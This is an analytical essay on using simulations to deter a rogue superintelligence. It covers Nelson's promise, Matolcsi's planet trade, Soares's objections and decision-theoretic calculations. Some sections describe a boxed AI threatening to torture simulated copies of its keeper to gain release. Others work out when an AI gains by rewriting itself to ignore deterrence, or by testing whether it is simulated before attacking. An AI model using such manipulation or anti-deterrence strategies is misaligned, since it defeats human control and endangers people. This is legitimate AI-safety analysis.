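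His reply to the coma argument uses a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with that number. Jane gives each number on the die a one in six chance, but she knows nothing about the six horses. If she hears that Mack won, she knows that the die matches the winning horse, so her ignorance about the horses affects what she should believe about the die. Similarly, the man who wakes from Elga's experiment learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so his uncertainty about who he is can make him uncertain about the coin.

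Weatherson also argues that indifference leads to paradox. In one case, an evil scientist rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise the scientist lets him go for now, makes two duplicates of him, and rolls once for both duplicates. If that roll isn't a six either, he makes two duplicates of each of them, and so on until he rolls a six. Each Odysseus seems to have a one in six chance of torture. But if the first six comes on the first roll, the scientist tortures one Odysseus out of one. If it comes on the second, he tortures two out of three, and on the third, four out of seven. However many rolls it takes, he tortures more than half of all the Odysseuses, so an Odysseus who considers himself equally likely to be any of them should put his chance of torture above one half.

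Weatherson doesn't think such paradoxes refute Elga, who can avoid the contradiction by giving up a plausible rule for combining probabilities. But the paradoxes are a reason to doubt that a simulator can give its target a precise probability of being a copy just by counting copies.

### An AI that threatens its keeper

In Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post "The AI in a box boxes you" (2010), the weaker party makes the threat. An AI confined to a computer tells its keeper, Dave, through a text terminal that unless he releases it, it will create several million conscious copies of him in the situation he was in five minutes ago. If they also refuse to release it, it will torture each of them for a thousand subjective years. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the box.

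If Dave believes that millions of copies of him exist and applies Elga's principle, he should be almost certain that he is one of them. But Dave has only the AI's word that the copies exist, whereas Dr. Evil knew that his letter was true. Making perfect copies would take detailed knowledge of Dave's brain, which the AI could hardly get from a few minutes of typed conversation.

The threat also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the AI's abilities. The AI creates the copies only if the real Dave refuses, so if Dave is a copy, the real Dave has already refused. An AI that can simulate Dave this well can also find out beforehand whether he will refuse. If he will, he has the usual advantage of a simulated player over a simulator that adapts to the player's choice.

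One reader imagined Dave answering with a threat of his own. Humans could save a copy of the AI and, once they had much faster computers, punish it in far more simulations than the few million it had threatened to run. This threat has the same credibility problem, since the AI would have to believe that people would make the effort to carry it out years later.

### Nelson's promise

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on the SL4 mailing list that simulations could be used to deter an AI. In his scenario, people in 2040 either build a strong Friendly AI and all is well, or accidentally release a rogue AI whose goal is to perform some calculation *C* to 400 decimal places. The rogue AI has read the whole internet, has invented self-replicating nanobots, and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone. Nelson asked how someone in 2007 could deter it, assuming that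 nothing could make the good outcome more likely.

His answer was to make a public promise. If the good outcome occurs, the promiser will wait until things have settled down, perhaps until 2050, and ask the Friendly AI to create a copy of the rogue AI that would otherwise have existed. The copy will have the goals, beliefs and observations that the original would have had, and will run until it believes it is about to destroy humanity. If it attacks, the promiser will switch it off before it can calculate *C*. If it instead rewrites its code to become friendly and calculates *C* harmlessly, the promiser will let it finish.

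The rogue AI of 2040 has read the promise on the internet. It can't tell whether it is the real AI in 2040 or the copy in 2050, so it may decide not to attack.

Nelson then suggested a second-order promise, because the Friendly AI would be much better than people at designing incentives. In 2050, the promiser would ask the Friendly AI which promise a person could have made in 2007 would have been most effective at persuading a rogue AI to become friendly. The promiser would then act as though they had made that promise. Nelson saw some danger that the Friendly AI would secretly refuse to cooperate, and promised to minimise that danger.

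Later that year he turned this into an "Open Promise" with limits, published on the blog that also carries Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). Keeping the promise must not use more than about one part in 100,000 of humanity's resources after humanity's success, or require anything that people at the time consider blatantly unethical. The promise must also raise humanity's expected utility by at least one part in 100,000. Reducing the chance of destruction from 50 per cent to less than 49.9995 per cent would be enough.

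Nelson came across Elga's paper a few weeks later. He suspected that Elga himself would not really surrender in Dr. Evil's place, though he admitted that nobody could test this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later mentioned the general idea briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture".

### When compliance pays

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion of Nelson's proposal, a commenter gave a numerical example of the choice facing an agent that doesn't know whether it is real.

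| | Agent is real | Agent is in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | −10 | +10 |
| Defies | +50 | −100 |

If *p* is the probability of being in the simulation, complying has an expected value of −10(1 − *p*) + 10*p*, or 20*p* − 10. Defying has an expected value of 50(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 50 − 150*p*. Complying is therefore better when *p* is above 6/17, or about 0.35. At the commenter's suggested probability of one half, complying yields 0 on average and defying yields −25.

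The threshold is 60/(60 + 110), or about 35 per cent, because a real agent does 60 better by defying and a simulated one does 110 better by complying. A simulator can lower it by increasing the rewards or punishments for copies, or by demanding less. The threshold may not settle what an agent with Weatherson's ranges of probability should do. If the range is 40 to 60 per cent, the agent should comply. If it is 20 to 80 per cent, defying is better at the low end and complying is better at the high end, so the simulator can't predict from the payoffs which the agent will choose.

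Another commenter rejected the calculation. If someone threatened to simulate her and torture the copy, she would tell them to go ahead because, in her view, only events in the real world matter, and her copies would agree. The commenter who had suggested the numbers interpreted this as giving much less weight to simulated payoffs. If they count for only a thousandth as much as real ones, the agent doesn't do better by complying until it is 99.8 per cent sure that it is in a simulation.

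This attitude is reasonable for an agent whose goals lie outside the simulation, and copies that share those goals would willingly sacrifice themselves. But a third commenter pointed out that it makes no sense for Nelson's AI, which only wants to see *C* completed. A calculation performed inside a simulation is a real calculation, so switching off the copy deprives the AI of something it values.

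### What the scheme needs

Nelson chose his example well, because many other goals can't be satisfied in a simulation. An AI that wants to make paperclips may not count simulated ones. It would then reason that if it is in a simulation, nothing it does will affect the number of real paperclips, so it may as well act as though it were in the real world. To influence such an AI, the simulators have to reward it with something outside the simulation.

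The AI's goal should also be achievable with finite resources. Suppose that destroying humanity would raise a real AI's chance of finishing *C* from 95 to 99 per cent, while a simulated AI is certain to finish if it relents and to fail if it attacks. The AI should relent if its chance of being in the simulation is above about 4 per cent. An AI that wants to compute as many digits as possible would give up far more by leaving the Earth alone, so the simulators would have to offer it correspondingly more.

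The copies must be unable to tell that they are in a simulation. One view in the 2010 discussion is that a very intelligent AI might notice small discrepancies, or work out that its universe doesn't allow detailed simulations with any plausible amount of resources. Another is that the simulation can be much simpler than reality, because a copy has never experienced reality and doesn't know how much detail to expect. The simulators could even edit its memory whenever it noticed something. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* describes a more extreme case, in which simulators delete evidence of the outside world from mathematics and logic. A single reliable difference would defeat the scheme. Similarly, several car makers once sold engines whose software recognised emissions tests and cut emissions only during them.

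Humans who succeed won't know which rogue AI they would otherwise have built. One critic said that nobody could promise to simulate them all, since an AI might want to calculate Mersenne primes, digits of π, or some other constant. The reply was that the simulators need only sample randomly from the AIs that people might have created. This works if the sampling is accurate. With a thousand equally likely goals, each would appear in a thousandth of the simulations and a thousandth of the real disasters, so an AI with any one of these goals would have the same odds of being simulated as if only one goal were possible.

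Adding more copies is less certain to help. Dr. Evil and Dup live in the same world, but Nelson's real rogue AI exists only if humanity fails, and the copies exist only if humanity succeeds. Elga's principle covers only copies in the same world, so it doesn't apply to Nelson's case. Suppose humanity had a 10 per cent chance of success. On one view of self-locating belief, an agent should weight each possible history by the number of copies it contains. Five copies are then enough to bring the chance of being in a simulation above 6/17. On another view, each history keeps its original probability however many copies it contains, so the chance stays at 10 per cent even with a million copies. The difficulty disappears if the universe is so large that both histories happen somewhere, because the original and the copies then belong to the same world in Elga's sense.

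Finally, the simulators have to keep their promise to run the test. By the time they can create the copy, humanity is safe, and running the test would help only people in a history that didn't happen. Nelson's 2012 list includes the possibility that people will no longer want to keep the promise, or will keep it in some trivial and convenient way. It also includes the possibility that the Friendly AI will run the simulations anyway because that follows from its decision theory, in which case promising in advance makes no difference.

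### Nelson's list of failures

Nelson's *Things that could go wrong* (2007) gives six ways in which an AI might be "deterrence-proof". It might destroy the world before it considers simulations. It might reason badly and reject the possibility that it is in one. Its makers, who believe their own world is real, might program it to assume the same, or it might evolve to act on that assumption. It might make many simulated copies of itself. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or they might forbid it to give in to rewards and punishments.

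Nelson considered the first four failures irrational, because AIs in this position would do better on average by taking the possibility of simulation seriously. But an AI could still make these mistakes and destroy people. He thought the scheme would probably fail, but that it had a non-negligible chance of success and might be worth pursuing given the stakes.

In a comment on the list, Michael Vassar added that the AI might find some other kind of simulation more likely than Nelson's. A small chance of an infinite payoff, in reality or in some other simulation, could also outweigh anything the simulators offered. Another correspondent suggested that the AI might use more and more computing power to find out whether its universe had a limit. A later critic argued that, before reading the promise, the AI could rewrite itself to ignore it.

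By 2012 Nelson had reorganised and extended his list. Simulating a rogue AI might take too many resources, break future ethical rules about creating intelligent beings, or give the AI a chance to escape. The AI might also be unable to conceive that it is in a simulation. Nelson's example was AIXItl, a theoretical design for an intelligent agent, which can't act sensibly in a world containing computers as powerful as itself. He also noted that people never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that the reason might apply to other minds too.

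The list also includes an AI that regards deterrence as coercion and, as a matter of policy, ignores it or retaliates. Whether Nelson's promise would provoke such an AI depends on what would have happened to the copy without the simulators. It would never have existed, so it would not have calculated *C*. If the copy defies the simulators, it ends up no better or worse off by that measure, so the promise is more like an offer than extortion. The letter to Dr. Evil is clearly a threat, because Dup would be far better off never having been created than being tortured.

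### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024) developed the idea into a trade in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through the universe, it should spend a small part of its resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does.

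The simulators reward the AI with ten planets in the real universe if it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leaves people alone. Before becoming much more intelligent, it must also bind itself to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, the simulators stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

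Suppose the AI values planets linearly, so that ten are worth ten times as much as one. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is in the simulation. If *p* is the chance that it is in such a simulation, sparing humanity has the higher expected value when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/11, or about 0.09. This reward also works if the AI values only real paperclips, because it can use the ten planets to make them.

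Matolcsi varies the reward with how the AI treats people. He would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give it two if it left some population permanently alive and free. With a reward of two planets, the threshold rises to one third. He would add ten planets for improvements to Earth that its inhabitants didn't really object to, which lowers the threshold to 1/21 if the improvements take no extra resources.

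An AI that cares only about its own survival should accept a much larger demand. Matolcsi would guarantee a simulated AI's survival only if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, which would be free to protect the old AI. An AI that merely spared humanity would have a 50 per cent chance of survival, and one that harmed people needlessly at most 25 per cent. Suppose a real AI would have a 99 per cent chance of surviving if it kept power and 95 per cent if it handed it over. Handing over power is then better than merely sparing humanity if the chance of being in the simulation is above about 7 per cent.

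The AI may lose more than a planet by sparing humanity, however. The fastest way to begin settling space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and each year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that the expansion of the universe removes about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies each year. Allowing for expanding alien civilisations as well, he puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. This is far more than ten planets, but he thinks enough people would contribute to cover the loss.

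The offer wouldn't prevent violence during the takeover. An AI racing against rivals might use weapons of mass destruction if it thought they would improve its chances, because the planets it would forfeit are worth very little compared with a universe.

### The exchange with Soares

Matolcsi was responding to Nate Soares, who co-wrote "Functional Decision Theory" and had argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that simulation arguments would not make a superintelligence spare humanity. Matolcsi agreed that people can't run convincing simulations with today's technology. Matolcsi also accepted that nobody can get half the universe by offering simulated AIs less than half in exchange, or compensate an AI entirely out of resources that it hands over, and that threatening AIs with torture would be wrong and might not work on an AI that refuses threats.

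None of this rules out Matolcsi's offer, which comes from a civilisation that has already won and offers more than it asks for in return. He keeps the server for AIs that refuse partly so that they won't see the offer as a threat. Soares also wrote that there was no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans. Matolcsi replied that humanity's successful descendants are among the most obvious candidates to simulate Earth at this moment, and that his own post was evidence of what they would reward.

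That reply may not be enough, because other simulators could want the opposite. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is in a simulation whose creators will give it ten planets for sparing humanity, and a 15 per cent chance that it is in one whose creators will give it ten for not sparing humanity. If it is in neither, it keeps one planet by attacking. Sparing humanity is then worth 2 planets on average and attacking is worth 2.15, so the AI attacks, even though the chance of Matolcsi's simulation is more than twice his threshold. Matolcsi acknowledges this danger but doubts that many other kinds of simulator would seem as likely as a successful humanity.

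Soares raised three further objections when someone suggested a similar trade in the comments on his post. The first was that 20 per cent confidence that humanity will succeed does not imply that it succeeds in 20 per cent of the branches of a quantum universe, because the outcome may already be almost settled. If success required 75 independent events, each with an even chance, it would occur in about one branch in 4 × 10²². The survivors would have to give up that many planets for each one spared, and Soares thought that all their matter would hardly be enough to trade for a single star.

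Matolcsi thought the chance was much higher than that. He also argued that the relevant chance is that of all civilisations similar enough to make the same offer, including ones that diverged from ours 200 years ago, rather than humanity's from its present position. If the chance was low, the successful civilisations could run more simulations. They could also simulate societies less competent than their own, so that an AI facing incompetent humans would suspect that more capable ones were watching.

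Soares's second objection was that survivors wouldn't know what the AIs in other branches wanted, since for every branch that makes paperclips, another might make giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi replied that a simulated AI brings its own goals, so the simulators can see what it wants before giving up any resources. Soares's third objection was that people might prefer to use the resources for themselves. He guessed that one large universe would be more than twice as good as two small ones. Matolcsi answered that many people would happily give up a few planets to save another Earth, and that they could do so from their own share without everyone's agreement.

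According to Matolcsi, Soares grudgingly agreed in the same comments that the trade might work. They then disagreed mostly about how often humanity succeeds and what the survivors would choose to trade for.

Commenters on Matolcsi's post questioned whether people would keep the promise. One compared it to a child promising to spend all his money as an adult on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour such a promise if it covered only one part in 100 million of his money. The commenter doubted that people in the far future would feel they owed their former selves even this. Another commenter pointed out that the young AI won't know whether the promise will be kept either, so it should assign a 50% chance to it. If humanity succeeds one time in five, and then runs either one simulation or none with equal probability, an AI that finds itself taking over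 the world has a one in nine chance of being in the simulation, which is still just above 1/11.

Another objection was that a victorious AI could run simulations too. If humanity wins 1 per cent of the time and then runs a thousand simulations, an AI that wins the other 99 per cent of the time needs to run only about ten per victory to match them. It could use these to reassure its earlier self that attacking is safe. This is Elga's brain race again, and the side more likely to win has the advantage. The commenter who raised the objection doubted that the race was necessary, because a well-designed AI would consider only how likely humanity was to win and how much humanity would then give it.

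Another critic thought the simulations were a distraction from the trade. He wrote that fooling a young superintelligence would be very hard and that older ones would probably retaliate against anyone who tried. Matolcsi agreed that an AI that maximises its expected number of planets wouldn't care whether the simulators ran one simulation and gave ten million planets or ran a million and gave ten for each. But he thought the first AI to take over might reason less abstractly, and that being outnumbered by its copies might persuade it when a distant trade would not.

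### Giving the AI the belief directly

Nelson and Matolcsi both hoped that an AI would read their promises and draw its own conclusions. *Message to Any Future AI* likewise presents a version of Nelson's scheme as an argument addressed to the AI, and warns the AI that it may be inside several levels of simulation. A more direct method is to build the AI to believe that it may be in a simulation.

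Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes Simulation Theology, a worldview for AI systems. It holds that reality is a simulation meant to train humanity. An AI that harms people makes the simulation less useful, so the simulation's operator becomes more likely to shut it down, which would also end the AI. Habdank draws on research reporting that people with psychopathic traits behave less antisocially if they believe that a god is always watching. He offers the worldview as a hypothesis to test on AI systems, not as a claim about reality.

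Simulation Theology doesn't need anyone to run a simulation or keep a promise, which removes the most demanding parts of Nelson's scheme. But it also removes the AI's reason to believe that the simulator cares about humans. An AI that examined the doctrine could accept that it might be in a simulation and still ask why the simulation should be for humanity rather than for the AI itself.

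## Whether a simulated agent can commit first

Nelson and Matolcsi both count on a rogue AI reading their promises and considering what it would lose if it were a copy. In May 2010, a commenter on LessWrong argued that the AI has a reason to rewrite itself before it first looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand such threats and is never in that position. People who simulate the AI later will find that the copy has already made the change, so the AI commits first even inside their simulation, where they meant to do so themselves.

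Nelson's simulators would run an exact copy of the rogue AI, so if the original would have rewritten itself in its first second, the copy does too. The copy later comes across the promise, cannot understand it, and attacks. The simulators switch it off, but this saves nobody, because the original could not understand the promise either. If the simulators know this in advance, they have no reason to run the copy.

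The commenter repeated the argument later that year but admitted to having no idea whether it was correct. An early respondent agreed that deterrence would fail if every AI rewrote itself to ignore threats from all agents, even those it considered irrational, and if every deterrent simulation counted as a threat, but asked why anyone should believe either condition would hold. Another reply was that the simulators might carry out the threat whether or not they expected the AI to have rewritten itself. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to rewrite itself.

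### When rewriting pays

The same discussion includes a short calculation of when the AI should rewrite itself. *Pb* is its chance of completing its calculation if it takes over the Earth, *Pg* is its chance if it complies, and *Pn* is the probability it assigns to not being in a simulation.

An AI that has rewritten itself always attacks. If it is real, it succeeds with probability *Pb*. If it is a copy, the simulators stop it and it never succeeds. Its overall chance is therefore *Pb* × *Pn*. An AI that hasn't rewritten itself complies, and succeeds with probability *Pg*. So rewriting is better if

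*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

If *Pb* is 0.99 and *Pg* is 0.90, the AI should rewrite itself only if *Pn* is above 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which means it sees less than about a 9 per cent chance that it is in a simulation. The calculation treats *Pn* as part of the AI's prior, because a perfect simulation and the real world would give it the same evidence. Its author concluded that people shouldn't build an AI that rejects the simulation argument.

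The inequality assumes that a compliant copy succeeds exactly as often as a compliant original. But the simulators control what happens to copies, so we can give a compliant copy its own chance of success, *R*. Complying then succeeds with probability *Pn* × *Pg* + (1 − *Pn*) × *R*, and rewriting is better if

*Pn* > *R* / (*R* + *Pb* − *Pg*).

With the same *Pb* and *Pg*, the threshold is about 0.92 if compliant copies always succeed, 0.85 if they succeed half the time, and 0.53 if they succeed one time in ten. Once *R* is high, the simulators gain more by asking for less than by raising *R* further. If complying lowered a real AI's chance of success only from 0.99 to 0.98, and *R* were 0.90, the AI would have to be about 99 per cent sure that it was real for rewriting to be the better choice.

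Being kind to copies that attack has the opposite effect. If these copies succeed with probability *S*, *R* − *S* replaces *R* in the formula. With *R* at 0.90 and *S* at 0.30, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.87. Matolcsi has moral reasons for providing a server for AIs that refuse his offer, but it weakens the incentive in this way.

The calculation also leaves out the option of reading the promise, understanding it and attacking anyway. An AI that does this succeeds with probability *Pb* × *Pn*, just like an AI that has rewritten itself. So the inequality describes when the AI should defy the simulators. Rewriting itself can help the AI only by changing what the simulators do.

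### Two outcomes that sustain themselves

The participants took the calculation no further. The reasoning that follows starts from their inequality but isn't theirs.

*Pn* depends on how many copies the simulators run, which may depend on what they expect the AI to do. Suppose humanity has an even chance of success and the simulators run one copy if it succeeds, so *Pn* is 0.5. The AI succeeds with probability 0.90 if it complies and about 0.50 if it has rewritten itself, so it stays responsive, meaning still able to understand the promise and act on it. Because the AI is responsive, running copies protects humanity in the histories where the AI is real, which gives the simulators a reason to keep running them.

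If the simulators know that the AI rewrites itself, running a copy would achieve nothing, so they don't run any and *Pn* is 1. The rewritten AI then succeeds with probability 0.99, compared with 0.90 if it complied.

| What the AI is known to do | What the simulators do | *Pn* | Success if it complies | Success if it has rewritten itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays responsive | Run one copy | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
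| Rewrites itself | Run no copies | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Each outcome is stable because neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Which one they reach depends on who commits first. If the AI knows that the simulators have committed to running copies whatever it does, it stays responsive. If the simulators know, before deciding whether to run copies, that the AI is certain to rewrite itself, they don't run any.

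Both sides may also commit, each without knowing what the other has done, as in a commitment race. If they do, the real AI destroys humanity, and the simulators spend resources on copies that can't understand them.

The 2010 objection places the AI's move inside the simulation, which is too late to stop the simulators from running a copy. The simulators first decide whether to run a copy, and later decide what to do with it. The copy rewrites itself before the second decision, but that doesn't help it, because it never completes its calculation if the simulators stop it, whether or not they also punish it. To benefit from the rewrite, the AI has to influence the first decision, so the simulators must know about the rewrite before the simulation starts.

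### What the AI gains if nobody simulates it

Even if the AI can discourage the simulators, it may not want to, because doing so wouldn't make it more likely to succeed. A real AI that has rewritten itself attacks and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone runs copies in another history.

Suppose the AI wants its calculation completed in as many possible histories as it can. If it complies and the simulators run a copy whenever humanity succeeds, the calculation is completed in 90 per cent of all histories. If it rewrites itself, the figure is 49.5 per cent, with or without simulations. An AI with this goal should therefore welcome Nelson's simulators. The 0.99 in the table is higher than 0.90 only because it leaves out the histories in which the AI never exists.

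An AI that cares only about its own success, and doesn't mind never having been created, would rather exist only where it is real and can attack. It therefore has a reason to discourage simulations.

Both kinds of AI have a reason to discourage simulators who harm copies. In the earlier example of an agent that may be in a simulation, if the odds of that are even, complying yields an average of 0 and defying yields an average of −25. If the agent rewrites itself and the simulators give up, there is no copy to lose 100. The agent then gains 50 in the half of all histories where it is real, an average of 25. Rewriting is therefore worthwhile if it has a better than even chance of deterring the simulators.

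An AI that makes itself unable to understand any simulation argument discourages offers as well as threats, so it matters whether every deterrent simulation counts as a threat, the question raised in the early reply. One participant in the 2010 discussion thought contributors to the original SL4 exchange had already repaired Nelson's scheme by turning it into cooperation. In their version, rogue and friendly AIs simulate one another for mutual benefit, and none of them needs to move first.

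### What tips the balance

The simulators may have to run an AI to find out whether it will rewrite itself. Suppose they run one test copy whenever humanity succeeds, and would reward it for complying. If humanity has an even chance of success, an AI about to rewrite itself has a 50 per cent chance of being the test copy. It should therefore stay responsive, so the test restores the deterrent that the rewrite was meant to remove.

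Such a test could also take little computation. The AI is supposed to rewrite itself before it looks at the world, so the simulators don't have to build a world to test whether it does. They can run its first few seconds and prepare a full simulation only if it doesn't rewrite itself.

The objection is therefore strongest when the simulators can predict the rewrite by reasoning about the AI's design, without running any part of it. The AI then has the same advantage as the simple predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor, because the other side treats the AI's choice as settled and adapts to it. A mature Friendly AI might well be able to predict a rewrite this way, but then it could presumably predict compliance too, and could reward the rogue AI by completing the calculation without running a copy of it. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*,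 Ryan Greenblatt argued that this kind of trade should work through prediction alone if the AI values resources roughly in proportion to their quantity and has a decision theory better than simple causal reasoning.

The more resources a simulation takes, the less sure the simulators must be that the AI is unresponsive before they give up. Suppose they value the survival of humanity at 100 in a history where the AI is real, and value the resources needed for a reward at 10 and for a simulation at 1. They choose their policy before knowing whether humanity will succeed, and the chances are even. If *q* is the probability that the AI is responsive, running a copy is worthwhile when 100*q* is greater than 1 + 10*q*, or when *q* is above about 1 per cent. If they value the resources for a simulation at 45, *q* has to be above 50 per cent. When simulation takes few resources, an AI can deter the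 simulators only by making them almost certain that it has rewritten itself.

This assumes that the simulators honour a policy chosen before they knew the outcome, but the AI doesn't need to be sure that they will. If they run a copy in a fraction *s* of the histories where humanity succeeds, *Pn* is 1/(1 + *s*). This falls below the threshold of 0.91 once *s* is above 0.1, so the simulators have to run copies, even if this achieves nothing, in only slightly more than one in ten of those histories.

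Nelson's Open Promise, which appears on the same blog as *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, has an escape clause. The people who made the promise don't have to do anything if no specific promise would have helped humanity enough. An AI known to be unreachable could therefore release them. But rogue AIs would find it hard to use this clause because the required benefit is so small. If humanity would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of destruction, and every responsive AI spared it, the promise would still bind people as long as slightly more than one rogue AI in 100,000 was responsive.

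The commenter Buck advised Matolcsi to commit only to thinking carefully about the scheme after humanity had succeeded, because such bargaining could be dangerous. Matolcsi then softened his promise. He would argue for the simulations, and spend a significant share of his own resources on them if necessary, unless a currently unknown reason against them came to light. The discovery that rogue AIs rewrite themselves could be such a reason. A flexible promise protects people from a foolish commitment, but it also gives the AI a chance to commit first.

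### Choosing before looking at the world

An AI that rewrites itself before looking at the world has to decide with very little information. It has to estimate its chances of taking over, what it would lose by complying, how likely humans were to succeed, and what successful humans would do. Most of this depends on facts about people that it can't work out from its own code.

Suppose the AI thinks humans are equally likely to be competent (*Pn* = 0.5) or hopeless (*Pn* = 0.99). If it rewrites itself without finding out which, its average chance of success is about 0.74. If it always complies, its chance is 0.90, assuming that compliant copies succeed as often as compliant originals. If it finds out first and attacks only if humans are hopeless, its chance is 0.94. So unless rewriting deters the simulators, the AI does best to find out before deciding whether to attack.

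The commenter gb made a related point about Matolcsi's proposal. Even if building an aligned AI is so hard that a rogue AI could become almost certain humans would never manage it, the rogue AI would need evidence to reach that conclusion, such as evidence of how intelligent humans are. Another commenter, habryka, didn't see why the AI would need to know anything in advance, since in an ordinary trade of this kind two superintelligences can spend as long as they like working out what the other would do.

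A young AI may have to act before it becomes a superintelligence. Greenblatt pointed out that sparing humans would set the AI back most during and just after its takeover, when it may still be poor at predicting what others will do. Future humans would know that its early behaviour didn't depend on what they did, so they would have no reason to offer anything in return, and the AI would know this too. He thought a binding and well-specified promise from humanity might solve the problem, because the AI could read the promise instead of predicting it. An AI that had already made itself unable to understand such promises would lose this option.

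Some AIs may never be able to choose before looking. An AI trained on text from the internet could have learned about Nelson's promise, and the objection to it, before it could rewrite itself. It could still remove its understanding later, but the simulators could copy it as it was before the change, when it had read the promise and had not yet decided what to do.

### Matolcsi's deadline

Matolcsi also wants the AI to rewrite itself early, but for the opposite purpose. To earn the reward, it must bind itself to spare humans before it is intelligent or well informed enough that it expects to be able to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it starts testing this first, the simulators treat it as having refused. His examples of such tests include building much more intelligent successors, running experiments that would take a great deal of computing power to simulate, and starting to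 colonise space on a scale that would force the simulators to model a much larger world.

His trade of ten planets for one illustrates the deadline's effect. Suppose the agent has a one-half chance of being in the simulation, and a test would reveal whether it is.

| What the AI does | Planets if real | Planets if simulated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds itself without testing | 0 | 10 | 5 |
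| Attacks without testing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tests first, with no deadline | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Tests first, with the deadline | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Without the deadline, the AI would do best to test first whether it is in a simulation. It would then spare the simulated humans and kill the real ones, so the scheme would fail. With the deadline, testing is no better than attacking, and the AI commits itself before it knows whether it is in a simulation.

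Once the AI has bound itself, it may start conquering the rest of the universe. As it does so, it will become more confident that it is real, since simulators would be unlikely to bother creating so large a world, but by then the commitment will already be part of its code.

Testing is hard to distinguish from ordinary thinking. An AI that merely estimates how likely humans were to succeed is already estimating its chance of being in a simulation. It might conclude that the chance is tiny and attack without running any forbidden test. Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could tamper with the AI's reasoning to make it underestimate humanity's chances. A real AI that reached a low estimate would then have less reason to trust it. He had doubts about the ethics of interfering with a mind in this way.

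The commenter gb proposed a gentler remedy. If humans had a good chance of success, an AI that sees them fail will suspect it is in a simulation anyway, because that would explain why they appear to have failed. The simulators could ask their own AI how likely humanity's success had been, and run most of their simulations in histories where it had depended on luck. The AI's probability of being in a simulation would then be roughly the same whatever humanity's chances were, so it would learn little by estimating them.

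The deadline also requires a commitment that will last after the doubt has gone. Elsewhere in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Wei Dai and Anthony DiGiovanni discussed whether an agent's earlier self has any authority over its later self. They used the standard case of a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue the traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him from a cash machine in town. The traveller gains by binding himself to pay before the driver decides, but once he reaches the machine he gains by keeping the money.

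Wei Dai had favoured updateless decision theory but no longer fully endorsed it. He was puzzled that an agent who cares only about the real world would want its earlier self to overrule its better-informed later self. DiGiovanni answered that what the later self has learned changes its incentives. An AI that has spared humanity and then becomes sure that it is real is like the traveller at the machine. If it had only formed an intention to spare people, it would now have a reason to abandon that intention. Matolcsi therefore demands a change to the AI's code, and his simulators would check that the change also binds its successors before rewarding the AI.

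It is difficult for the AI to make such a change reliably, because it would in effect have to solve the alignment problem for itself. Matolcsi allows it as much time as it needs and thinks the extra burden is small, since a sensible AI would want to solve that problem anyway before building more intelligent successors. Nelson's 2012 list includes the less hopeful possibility that even a tiny change in the AI's behaviour carries a minimum loss or risk that humans can't compensate for.

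For example, suppose an AI could settle a billion billion planets, and binding itself adds a one in a billion chance of a mistake that ruins everything. The expected loss is a billion planets, so an offer of ten is far too small. Matolcsi thought people could easily raise about one part in ten million of their resources for an AI that would lose a lot by waiting. If humanity also had a billion billion planets, that would be 100 billion planets, which would cover this risk too.

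### Binding oneself against simulators' offers

An AI could use the time before Matolcsi's deadline to commit to rejecting every offer from a simulator. With the figures in the table, this would reduce its average from 5 planets to 0.5, the same as attacking, so it would need a good reason to commit.

A commenter called Lao Mein suggested that an AI that accepts arguments like Matolcsi's would also accept them from others, who would exploit it so badly that it would never take over the world. Greenblatt answered this sort of objection by saying that the AI expects to gain from this particular trade. An AI that can tell good offers from bad ones doesn't have to refuse them all, although a young AI may not be able to tell them apart.

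Another commenter compared the offer to a bet proposed by someone who has already seen how the coin landed. If that person offers odds of 99 to 1 on heads, the coin probably landed tails. The comparison is imperfect, because Matolcsi wrote his offer without knowing which history he was in, and a real AI and a simulated one read the same words. The offer therefore doesn't reveal whether the AI is real. But the simulators do know how many copies they run and whether they honor the offer, and the AI can't check either.

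Soares gave a more principled reason for refusal. Some AIs might care about their own experiences, weighted by how many copies have them. He argued that simulating many copies of such an AI would be a way to threaten it, and that a sane AI would ignore the threat.

Suppose a real AI can settle a million planets and cares about the average result for itself and its copies. Without simulations, it expects a million planets. If simulators create one copy for each original, it averages 500,004.5 planets by accepting Matolcsi's offer and 500,000 by refusing it. Either way, adding a copy that can never have more than ten planets cuts the average to about half. If a known policy of refusal would stop the simulators from creating copies, the AI would do much better to adopt it.

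For an AI that wants as many planets as possible across all histories, the same simulations are a genuine offer, because the copy's ten planets add to its total and it would not get them if nobody simulated it. Soares agreed with the critic who had called the simulations a distraction from the trade. He also doubted that people could deliberately build an AI with the particular irrationality that would make the copies matter, which he thought would be about as hard as building an aligned AI.

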